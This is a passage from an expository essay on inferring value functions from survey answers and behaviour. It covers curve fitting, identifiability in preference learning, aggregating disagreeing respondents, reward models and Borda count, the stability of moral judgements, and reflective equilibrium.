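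Combining kinds of data can help if each provides information that the other doesn't. Suppose a score is the sum of one curve for income and another for health. Gambles over income reveal the shape of the income curve, and gambles over health reveal the shape of the health curve, but neither reveals how much a given change in income is worth in health. A single trade-off between the two provides that information, if the respondent can state it accurately.

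### Where the British curves diverge

The three curves fitted to the British medians are close together over most of the range that the survey covered, but further down they diverge:

| Step in life satisfaction | Power | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 to 3 | 111 | 95 | 91 |
| 1 to 2 | 158 | 105 | 97 |
| 0 to 1 | No finite value | 116 | 103 |

These functions aren't equivalent, so further questions could distinguish between them. Until someone asks those questions, the analyst's choice of curve determines how much priority the most dissatisfied people get. For example, one policy might move 1,000 people from 1 to 2, and another might move 2,500 people from 8 to 9. The first policy scores higher under the power curve, by about 158,000 to 136,000. The second scores higher under the exponential, by 134,000 to 105,000, and under the line by a slightly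 larger margin.

The value for the step from 0 to 1 is missing because of a choice about how to record the data. The fits place each step at its starting level, and zero raised to a negative power has no finite value. Taken literally, the fits imply that helping one person from 0 to 1 would outweigh any number of improvements higher up the scale. The survey never asked about this step, so no respondent expressed that view.

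If the analyst places each step at its midpoint instead, the power curve gives the step from 0 to 1 a value of about 271, which is 2.5 times the value of the step from 2 to 3. The analyst could also calculate the change in the welfare function over the whole step. Under the sum of square roots, which is close to Layard and Oparina's summary of their results, moving from 0 to 1 adds 1 and moving from 2 to 3 adds 0.318, so the first step is worth 3.1 times as much as the second.

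Midpoints also raise the power curve's α from about 0.52 to 0.57, because the fit depends on the logarithm of each level. Adding half a point changes the logarithm of 3 more than that of 9, so the logarithmic range from the lowest level to the highest shrinks from 1.10 to 1.00. The answers fall by the same amount over this shorter range, so the slope has to be about 10% steeper. The typical miss is about 6% with either placement, so an analyst who reports α should say where on the scale each step was placed.

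### Sensible values or reversed ones

Everything so far assumed that the analyst knows roughly how people turn scores into answers. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour, including any irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

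They point out that any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. In a survey, the response model takes the planner's place. A respondent who picked the equal outcome seven times in ten might score outcomes by the minimum and pick the wrong one by mistake 30% of the time. Or she might want the worst-off person to have as little as possible, and pick the outcome she considers worse 70% of the time. Both explanations give the equal outcome a probability of 0.7, so both have a loss of 6.1. Similarly, reversing the signs of both f and β in the logistic formula leaves every probability unchanged.

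Held-out data can't distinguish the two explanations, because they also predict the same answers to every question that nobody has asked yet. The menu search described earlier avoided this problem only by capping the slip rate at 0.5. That cap is what Mindermann and Armstrong call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about values or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

The choice among functions that fit the same answers matters a great deal if a machine is supposed to act on the values, but not if the goal is only to predict answers. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an existing theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

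The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that produces the person's behaviour. Running it gives the behaviour itself.
2. Add a few lines that say "the person values nothing and simply behaves like this". The result is a pair with an empty reward function that is only slightly longer than the shortest pair.
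3. Alternatively, take the sensible pair and reverse the sign of both the reward function and the planner. This also adds very little.
4. The sensible pair has to specify which behaviour is a mistake and how large each mistake is, so it is probably much longer than the shortest pair.

As evidence for the last step, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people has to specify how large the effect was and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even for one person from one occasion to the next.

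The first two steps are convincing for most ordinary programming languages, but they show only that the empty pair is nearly as short as the shortest one. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the empty pair would be longer. A common way of turning length into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the empty pair about 1,000 times less likely than the sensible one. The argument against simplicity therefore needs the fourth step, which Mindermann and Armstrong present as a conjecture. Their evidence makes it plausible that a sensible account of a person is long, but it is weaker evidence that a shorter account of the same behaviour exists. A long account of values and mistakes might still be the shortest way to generate what someone does.

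The reversed pair is a harder problem because the case for it doesn't depend on the conjecture. The two pairs differ by only a symbol or so, and how the analyst recorded the data can determine which is shorter. Suppose the data list each person's shortfall from a perfect life, d₁ and d₂, and the respondent always picks the outcome with the smaller total shortfall. In a sensible description, she scores outcomes by −(d₁ + d₂) and picks the higher score. In a description without the minus sign, she scores them by d₁ + d₂ and picks the lower score. The second description is shorter, but it implies that she wants people to be worse off and gets every question wrong.

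### Justifying an assumption about mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong still hope that a few simple assumptions about the reward function and the planner would let an observer learn the rest from data. It helps an analyst to ask whether those assumptions have any support besides the answers they are meant to explain.

Some studies have evidence that fixes the sign of the value function. Knox and colleagues knew their participants' scoring function because they had taught it to them. An analyst can do something similar in a survey by including questions such as whether the respondent would prefer to receive £50 or £20. If she chooses £50, someone who defends the reversed explanation, that she has the opposite values and chooses against them, has to say either that she wants less money, or that she reasons correctly about money and backwards about other people's welfare. The first is hard to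 believe, and the second makes the explanation longer because it needs a rule for when the reversal applies. So simplicity can help the analyst choose between the explanations once she has fixed the sign for one kind of question.

As a defender of the original argument could point out, "people want more money" is also a normative assumption. But it is much weaker than an assumption about the value of equality, and people who disagree about equality can still accept it.

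However, the money question doesn't settle the more realistic ties. It shows that the respondent can pick the option she wants, but not whether she gives strangers half the weight of neighbours because of her values or a bias. Researchers can reasonably disagree about that. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In such cases the analyst should state the assumption and show how the fitted values change without it.

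A different type of question can sometimes distinguish a value from a mistake. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies people who face temptation. Someone who orders cake at a restaurant that also serves salad may prefer cake, or may wish to eat salad but be unable to resist the cake. More orders from the same menu won't show which is true. But if they would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, temptation is the better explanation, because someone who preferred cake would have no reason to avoid it.

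Milli proves that an analyst who ignores temptation can't recover what people want before they are tempted. Asking people to compare menus can recover it, using on the order of n² log n questions for n items, or n log n for an approximate answer. This assumes that people anticipate their own temptation. Milli also describes a model for Twitter that relies on one clear signal, a user's request not to see a post, to work out what likes, replies and other behaviour reveal about the value of posts to that user.

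Skalse and Abate review attempts to build better response models, either by adding known human tendencies such as risk aversion or by learning the model from data. They expect these attempts to reduce misspecification but never to remove it completely.

### Finding data that break the tie

If the tied functions aren't equivalent, the most direct remedy is to ask a question on which they predict different answers. For the British curves, that could be a choice between raising 1,000 people from 1 to 2 and raising 2,500 people from 8 to 9.

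An analyst working from observed behaviour can look for a new situation instead. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can freely change the effects of an agent's actions needs only a few experiments to learn everything about its rewards except their zero point and unit. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a condition under which observing two agents with the same rewards in different situations narrows those rewards down further than observing one.

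In the earlier example of the room, the reward for entering and the penalty for leaving cancel exactly for someone with a discount factor of 0.91, so that person's behaviour can't reveal either. They don't cancel for someone with a discount factor of 0.9, so watching both people can reveal them.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show for yes-or-no decisions. They use the example of a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is certain, every sensible doctor treats the patients who are having one and nobody else, so the decisions don't reveal how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. When the diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient if

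chance of a heart attack ≥ c

where c is the cost of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c is the cost of failing to treat someone who needs it. A doctor who starts treating at a chance of 20% has a c of 0.2, and so considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The analyst finds c by looking for the chance at which decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell show that ln(2/δ)/(dε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and about 74 decisions give an estimate within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. If there are no uncertain cases, the analyst can't estimate c this precisely from any number of decisions.

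This still works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. A doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate, but make the best decisions possible with those two measurements. If the analyst knows which measurements the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough, as long as enough cases are close calls given those measurements. If the analyst doesn't know, the analyst needs more decisions and a further technical condition must hold. This doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong, because the analyst assumes the doctor uses those measurements well.

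A survey can use the same idea by asking, for example, how likely it must be that a village lacks clean water before it is worth sending an engineer. The main risk is that people misjudge probabilities, and Laidlaw and Russell note that real decisions may not follow expected utility. If a respondent gives a threshold of 20% but treats that chance as if it were 26%, her answer implies that a missed village is four times as bad as a wasted trip, when she considers it only 2.8 times as bad.

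### Restricting the space or keeping the whole set

An analyst can also break a tie by assuming an axiom that rules out some of the functions. Of the three British curves, only the power curve satisfies scale invariance, and only the exponential satisfies translation invariance. Assuming either axiom adds no evidence about what the respondents think, so the analyst needs a separate justification for it, such as answers to other questions that test the axiom.

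An analyst who has no justification for choosing one function can keep every function that fits. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021), in *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices*, explain that functions which agree on all the comparisons a person has made can disagree on new ones, so relying on a single function is somewhat arbitrary. They describe methods that use the whole set of fitting functions. One outcome is *necessarily* preferred to another if it is at least as good under every function in the set, and *possibly* preferred if it is at least as good under at least one.

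For the respondent whose choices put her p between 0.25 and 0.5, the power mean of (16,1) is between 5.06 and 6.25. If she uses a power mean, she must therefore prefer (16,1) to (5,5) and (7,7) to (16,1). Whether she prefers (16,1) to (6,6) depends on where in the range her p lies, and the analyst should report that her answers don't determine this.

For larger spaces, a computer can treat each answer as a constraint, such as "the score of A is higher than the score of B", and search for a function that satisfies all of them. To test whether A is necessarily preferred to C, the analyst adds the constraint that C scores higher than A. If no function satisfies all the constraints, the preference for A is necessary. Because respondents make mistakes, a practical version keeps every function whose loss is close to the lowest. A margin of 3, for instance, excludes functions that make the answers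 less than a twentieth as probable as the best function does.

An analyst can also report the share of compatible functions that favour each outcome, but this share depends on how the analyst samples the functions. Of the three British curves, two favour raising 2,500 people from 8 to 9 over raising 1,000 from 1 to 2. Adding seven more power curves with exponents close to the fitted one would change the share to two out of ten, even with the same answers from respondents. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate such shares by sampling from the set of compatible functions, and use them to build one representative function whose parts show how much each criterion contributes. This is useful when someone needs a complete ranking with reasons.

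The conclusions that all three curves share don't have this weakness. Under all three, helping the 1,000 dissatisfied people is better if the alternative raises fewer than about 1,810 people from 8 to 9, and the alternative is better if it raises more than about 2,920. Between those numbers, the result depends on the curve. Adding other functions that fit could widen this range but never narrow it, so an analyst who starts with only a few candidate functions will report more agreement than the answers support.

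## When respondents disagree or change their answers

A function fitted to many people's answers may describe none of them. Suppose 100 people compare (9,1) with five equal outcomes: (0,0), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (6,6). Half add up the utilities, half look only at the worse-off person, and nobody makes a mistake. All 100 prefer (9,1) to (0,0), and all prefer (6,6) to (9,1). On the other three questions, the people who add choose (9,1) and the others choose the equal outcome, so the answers to each question split 50 to 50.

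Half the respondents have no aversion to inequality, and the other half care only about the minimum. An analyst who pools their answers and fits a power mean with a logistic response model gets p = 0 and a β of about 0.87, which describes someone with a moderate aversion to inequality who makes mistakes quite often. The apparent mistakes are disagreements between the two groups.

The pooled percentages give some warning, since the fitted model predicts that 30% of people choose (2,2) and 70% choose (4,4), when the true figure is 50% for both. Each person's own answers give a clearer sign. If everyone shared one rule and made errors independently on each question, only about 21% of people would choose the same way on all three middle questions, but here everyone does. The analyst can run this check only if the data record who gave which answer.

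### Four ways to fit a group

| Fit | What it assumes | Answers needed | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled function | Everyone has the same values | Few from each person | It treats disagreement as slips |
| One function per person | People have nothing in common | Many from each person | It copies each person's slips |
| Hierarchical model | People's values vary around a common centre | A moderate number from each of many people | It pulls unusual people towards the centre |
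| Mixture of groups | There are a few types of people | Several from each person, and enough people of each type | It invents groups or merges real ones |

A *hierarchical model* estimates everyone's values together, and uses what it learns about the population to improve the estimate for each person. Take the equal outcome that someone considers exactly as good as (9,1). Suppose that across the population this level has a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Ann has answered only a few questions, which put her level at 4.5 with a standard error of 1.5. The combined estimate is

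w × 4.5 + (1 − w) × 3, where w = 1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 0.31

This gives an estimate of about 3.5. With ten times as many answers, Ann's standard error falls to 0.47, w rises to 0.82, and the estimate is 4.2. The more answers a person gives, the more their estimate depends on those answers rather than on everyone else's.

Borrowing does harm if the population isn't bell-shaped. In the example of 100 people, everyone's level is either 1 or 5, so a bell curve centred on 3 pulls a person with few answers towards a view that nobody holds. A *mixture* suits this population better. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several groups, and that the probability of all her answers together is

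π × P(answers if she uses the sum) + (1 − π) × P(answers if she uses the minimum)

where π is the share of people who use the sum. If the groups are equally large and people slip one time in ten, a single choice of (3,3) over (9,1) makes it 90% likely that she uses the minimum. A second choice of the same kind raises this to 99%.

The analyst needs at least two answers from each person. With only one each, a population split between the sum and the minimum looks exactly like one in which everyone answers the middle questions at random. The number of groups is hard to determine, because an extra group nearly always improves the fit, and a mixture fitted to a smooth spread of opinion will still divide it into groups. Each number of groups is therefore worth testing on people left out of the fitting.

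### Shared meanings, different weights

People may agree on what makes a journey safe but disagree about how much safety matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, designed a mixture around this idea. Everyone shares one function for each value, which scores how well a course of action promotes it. Each group then has its own weights:

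score for a group = w₁ × (score on value 1) + w₂ × (score on value 2) + …

Respondents compare pairs of actions overall and on each value separately. The separate comparisons help distinguish someone who rejects a route because she thinks it very dangerous from someone who thinks it slightly dangerous but cares a great deal about danger. The algorithm puts each respondent in the group whose weights best predict her overall comparisons, then re-estimates the weights and the shared scores, and repeats both steps. It chooses how many groups to keep by balancing the accuracy of its predictions against the difference between the two most similar groups.

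Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this only on simulated agents. In one task, 15 firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives at all costs, with three agents for each of five sets of weights. In the other, 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort, with two agents for each of 14 sets of weights. Every agent initially supplied 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each value, half for fitting and half for testing, and supplied more on request as the algorithm learned. About 80% of the behaviour they compared was nearly optimal under some agent's weights, and the rest was random.

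Over ten runs, the fitted groups reproduced an average of 97% of the held-out overall comparisons for the firefighters and 91% for the drivers. The algorithm found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups of drivers, although there were 14 sets of weights among them. So accurate predictions are weak evidence that the number of groups is right. Drivers with similar weights make nearly the same choices, so merging them lowers accuracy only slightly.

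The experiment also gave every agent the same meaning for each value, so it shows that the algorithm can often recover shared meanings when they exist, though for comfort it matched only 75% of the drivers' comparisons. It doesn't show that real people share these meanings. If two people mean different things by "comfort", a model with one shared function may represent this as a difference in weights.

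Fitting each agent separately avoids the grouping problem, but correlated values remain a problem. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn weights for individual agents, again in simulation. One test involves choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values in that test make the weights harder to learn, as with happiness and freedom in the earlier example.

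### What pooled comparisons add up to

Developers of AI systems usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, and the model's inputs don't identify who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the resulting scores mean. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs, including who is answering, what instructions they had and what mood they were in.

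They prove that a logistic model fitted to such data ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. It has a simple core:

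1. At the lowest loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the actual one. (If it were too low, raising that option's score would improve the fit.)
2. In a logistic model, an option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, and so a higher average.
3. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the actual average win rates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It can tell them about Pell Grants, which are American grants for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and users get these utilities from three possible responses (the numbers are new here):

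| Response | High-income users | Low-income users | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% | 0 |
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% | 2.6 |
| Campus news | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 0.7 |

The response about grants has the highest average utility but the lowest fitted score, because each comparison counts the same however much is at stake. High-income users slightly prefer the other responses, while low-income users badly need the grants.

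A better way of fitting the same comparisons can't solve this. If low-income users got a utility of 4 from the grants instead of 20, they would still rank the three responses in the same order, so every comparison would be the same. But the average utility of the grants would be 1.6, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons with hidden context can always recover the order of average utilities. The analyst needs other information, such as ratings or gambles, and a way to put different people's utilities on one scale.

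The two rankings do agree if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. That might hold when people differ a little about everything, but it fails for the grants, where the disagreement is concentrated on one response.

Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose three people rank three options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but Borda count chooses B, which wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learning collective decision rules, lists among Borda count's known defects that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other. Without C, A would win, so adding an outcome to a survey can change which of two others scores higher, even if nobody changes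 her mind. The three people who favour A could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean score μ and a spread σ:

P(A over B) = N((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

This is Thurstone's model, except that the spread can differ between options. A large σ indicates that people's judgements of that option depend on context the model doesn't include. The analyst can also calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options rather than from this hidden context.

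They tested this on conversations with an AI assistant, where raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With this version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed.

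They then tried the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data gave the harmful response the higher score for 25% of these prompts. For a model that learned a full distribution of scores for each response, the figure was 32% when they used the average score and 13% when they used a score near the bottom of the distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

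The improvement therefore came from treating disagreement as a reason for caution. That makes sense when some raters consider a response harmful. It would be a mistake in the college example, because the grants' lowest score is the 1 from high-income users, and cautious scoring would still rank the grants last. A spread of scores shows where people disagree, but the analyst still has to decide whose view should count and by how much.

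### Fitting the rule for combining preferences

One possible solution is to treat the rule for combining preferences as another function to infer. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, did this in an experiment where each participant, called a Social Planner, saw how five other people ranked three options and picked one for the group. Some choices assigned work tasks to online workers, and others sent a donation to a Swiss political party. One in four planners had a real group among the cases they judged, but they didn't know which it was, so any choice might have consequences.

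About 3 × 10³⁵ rules are possible with five people and three options, even if every rule must treat all people alike and all options alike. Ambuehl and Bernheim compared 22 candidates. Fifteen were *scoring rules*, which give an option 1 point for each person who ranks it first, s points for each who ranks it second and 0 points for each who ranks it last. Four were runoffs, which eliminate options in stages. The other three choose options that no sufficiently large majority would replace with another option. The required majority ranges from a simple majority to unanimity.

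The planners judged 17 sets of rankings on which these rules differ. One has the same form as the example above, with three people ranking the options A, B, C and two ranking them B, C, A. A gets 3 points and B gets 2 + 3s, so a planner picks B if her s is above 1/3. In another, four people rank C first and one ranks it last, while all five rank B second. C gets 4 points and B gets 5s, so a planner picks B only if her s is above 0.8.

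Ambuehl and Bernheim assigned each planner to the rule that best matched their choices. The overwhelming majority matched scoring rules, and more than 60% matched one with s above 0.5, which favours compromise more strongly than Borda count (s = 0.5) does. Few planners followed the majority, and the two most common rules were Borda count and one close to picking the option that the fewest people rank last.

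The shortlist seems to have included most of the rules planners used. A search for clusters among the choices found only one unlisted rule that more than 2% of planners used, and it differed from a listed rule on one of the 17 questions. The fitted rules also predicted choices in the other setting well, although the mix shifted slightly between work and politics. Surveys of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave similar results.

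The planners also seem to have read strength of feeling into the rankings. Their choices stayed consistent when Ambuehl and Bernheim made an unchosen option unavailable but still showed where people ranked it, but many choices changed when the researchers also deleted it from the rankings. Planners apparently treated a preference for B over an unpopular option as information about how much someone liked B.

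An analyst could use these results to combine respondents' value functions the way people think groups should combine preferences, but the planners disagreed too. Where four people rank C first and everyone ranks B second, a planner who uses Borda count picks C and one with an s of 0.9 picks B. The analyst would still need a way to choose between the planners' rules. Letting most planners decide would apply majority rule, which few of them used, and new people asked how to combine the planners' rules may disagree as well.

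The experiment still reduces the problem, because different rules often give the same result. In the example with three people against two, B wins under every scoring rule with s above 1/3, so planners who use Borda count agree with those who want more compromise. The analyst can accept such results without deciding which planner is right.

It is less clear that rules for combining preferences about tasks should apply to moral views. A planner may compromise between people who like different kinds of work but refuse to compromise with a moral view she considers wrong. Ambuehl and Bernheim designed their experiment to exclude cases in which planners discount preferences they disagree with, but those may be the most important cases for moral views.

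### Answers that change

The same person can also answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with only the order of the information changed. In their larger study, they recruited 82 people and analysed data from the 52 who answered at least half the questions.

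People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, with the exceptions falling at random, will give different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong with a similar result, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their view on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

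Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers, since they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores under a weighted sum fitted to that person's own answers. A logistic response model predicts this pattern, but it makes the analyst's task harder because close comparisons also reveal the most about a person's weights.

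Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of one person used a single session each and so were less precise than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of single sessions agreed only 89% of the time. About half of the 20% disagreement could therefore come from having too few answers per session.

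*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when choosing between the patients involved more trade-offs. Agreement between models fitted to the same person's different sessions also fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

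A respondent's answers could change for at least three reasons. She may have settled values but make random slips. She may be working out what she thinks as she answers. Or she may have had a settled view and then changed it. An analyst should account for slips in the response model, give later answers more weight if the respondent was still working out her view, and fit separate functions to the periods before and after a real change.

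The order of the answers can help separate these causes. Suppose two people each choose patient A five times and patient B five times in ten sessions. One chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, while the other switches back and forth. Both have a stability of 50%, because that measure does not depend on order. But if the first person's answers had fallen in random order, they would have formed two unbroken blocks less than 1% of the time, so she probably changed her view.

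Repeating a question within a session also helps separate slips from changes of view, because slips can happen within minutes while a change of view usually takes longer. Suppose repeated answers agree 82% of the time within a session and 74% a week apart. A slip rate of one in ten explains the 82%. If a share c of people reverse their view during the week, agreement between sessions is 0.82 × (1 − c) + 0.18 × c, so c is about 12.5%. This assumes that slips are independent and that people don't remember their earlier answers. If they do remember, the slip rate will look too low.

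We can't tell from choices alone why a view changed. Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants, those with the most consistent answers, tended to rely on fewer patient features in later sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better evidence. They may equally have become tired and ignored information they would want to consider, in which case their earlier answers are better. Both explanations predict the same shift in the fitted weights.

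Another 153 participants had unstable answers and unstable fitted models. A neural network fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the most stable group. For three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues used for training, its errors on the unstable group also increased over later questions. A language model trained on everyone's answers together made more errors than the individual networks in every group, so pooling didn't improve the predictions, though the comparison also involves different kinds of model.

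Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. An analyst could show a respondent her earlier and later answers to the same question, in random order and without dates, and ask which she stands by and why. If she says she had overlooked the patient's children, the change looks like a correction. If she says she now thinks children shouldn't count, she has changed her values, and no single function will fit both sets of answers.

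## From a good fit to a definition of value

Suppose that people's answers are stable and that one function predicts nearly all of them. Someone might conclude that the function gives the value of outcomes, and that a government or a machine should act on it. That conclusion depends on a longer argument:

1. The function explains people's judgements better than any other candidate.
2. People's judgements track value, so an outcome that people judge to be better usually is better.
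3. No rival function explains the judgements about as well but disagrees on questions that matter.
4. A function that is right about familiar outcomes is also right about unfamiliar ones.
5. So the function gives the value of outcomes.
6. It is appropriate to choose whichever outcome has the highest value.
7. So it is appropriate to choose whichever outcome the function scores highest.

Fitting can show that a function explains the judgements well and that it has no close rival. How close a rival can be before it matters depends on the decision. The three British curves disagree mainly about the least satisfied people, so the choice between them matters most for decisions that affect those people. Ruling out Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed values also requires an assumption about the mistakes people make. The rest of the argument from a good fit to a definition of value needs support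 that a better fit can't provide.

### Judgements can be wrong

A function fitted to people's guesses about how far a ball will roll describes those guesses, whether or not they are correct. Rolling the ball would test the guesses, but we have no similar test for a judgement about inequality.

A description of people's judgements doesn't by itself justify a standard. In a society that kept slaves, a survey of free citizens might have found a stable function that gave enslaved people's welfare almost no weight. That function could have predicted held-out answers better than every rival function, with close to the highest achievable accuracy, and still have been a terrible guide to what to do. As Schokkaert and Tarroux put it, a view of justice doesn't become ethically acceptable just because a majority supports it.

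Some philosophers would reply that there is no independent value for judgements to track, because value depends on what people judge to be valuable. They usually mean what people would judge if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. The analyst still has to infer those judgements from survey answers.

People's answers can also conflict with a scale they have just accepted. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 356 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0, which felt neither good nor bad, to 100, the greatest bliss imaginable. Very mild happiness was 1 and very mild unhappiness was −1. Different participants saw different combinations:

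| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Percentage at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly (1) | Mildly (−1) | 65% | 50% |
| Extremely (100) | Extremely (−100) | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly (1) | Extremely (−100) | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely (100) | Mildly (−1) | 62% | 1% |

The last column is a new calculation in which "mildly" means 1 and "extremely" means 100. With these values, the average answer in the third row implies that a world is acceptable when 180 people suffer as badly as possible and 820 feel slightly better than neutral, for a total of about −17,000. Giving extra weight to suffering makes this answer harder to defend. The participants responded to intensity, but far too little for the scale they were using, and a function fitted to their answers would have the same fault.

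### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

A common reply is to give more weight to *considered judgements*, those people make when they know the relevant facts, have time to think and have nothing to gain from the answer. This can change the results. Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, participants more strongly preferred the population with the better total.

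Philosophers often go further and use *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with John Rawls. A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together.

Suppose she starts with the principle that a population is better if its average welfare is higher, using the same scale from −100 to 100. She considers ten people at −100. Adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average to about −99, but she judges that another miserable life makes things worse. She therefore switches to total welfare, which the eleventh person lowers from −1,000 to −1,090.

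The total has its own difficulty, because it ranks 100,000 people at 1 (a total of 100,000) above 1,000 people at 90 (a total of 90,000). This is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. She could avoid it by counting only welfare above a threshold of 5, which changes the scores to −400,000 and 85,000. But then adding ten people at 3 changes the total by −20, while adding one person at −10 changes it by −15, so it would be better to add one person who suffers than ten people whose lives are worth living.

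She now has to give up something she found convincing. She might decide that she had pictured life at 1 as worse than it is and withdraw her objection to the large population, or she might keep the threshold and accept its consequences.

Ordinary fitting has no such step. It treats a judgement that conflicts with the function as an error to minimise, and gives it the same weight whether the person would defend it or drop it at once. An analyst can combine the two methods by showing respondents the most surprising implications of the fitted function, asking what they want to revise, and fitting again.

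One objection to reflective equilibrium is that people who start with different judgements can end up with different principles, each consistent. A prejudiced person may only become more consistently prejudiced. Schokkaert and Tarroux recommend including other people's judgements, partly because the person reflecting is so often a well-paid professor, whose position may influence their intuitions. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, also defends a "modestly public" version of the method, which gives public opinion a role. Including other people's judgements helps with one person's blind spots, but not with those that a whole society shares.

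### Evidence or a vote

Public judgements can also matter without being correct. Layard and Oparina think that how much priority to give the less satisfied is an ethical question, but that public opinion matters for policy. On this view, because a government represents its citizens, it can use the fitted function without claiming that the function gives the true value of outcomes.

Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, defend this use of public preferences in health policy because people pay for the health system and live with its decisions, and because often no answer is objectively best. They also think that estimates of public preferences can help philosophers who use reflective equilibrium, but stress that their results are not prescriptive. Schokkaert and Tarroux add the practical reason that even a reformer who thinks the majority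 is wrong has to persuade it, and so needs to know what it thinks.

An analyst should decide whether to treat the answers as evidence or as votes, because that affects how to weight them. The analyst can reasonably give less weight to the British respondents who couldn't make sense of the question about life satisfaction if the answers are evidence, but not if they are votes, since a citizen who finds a question confusing still gets a vote.

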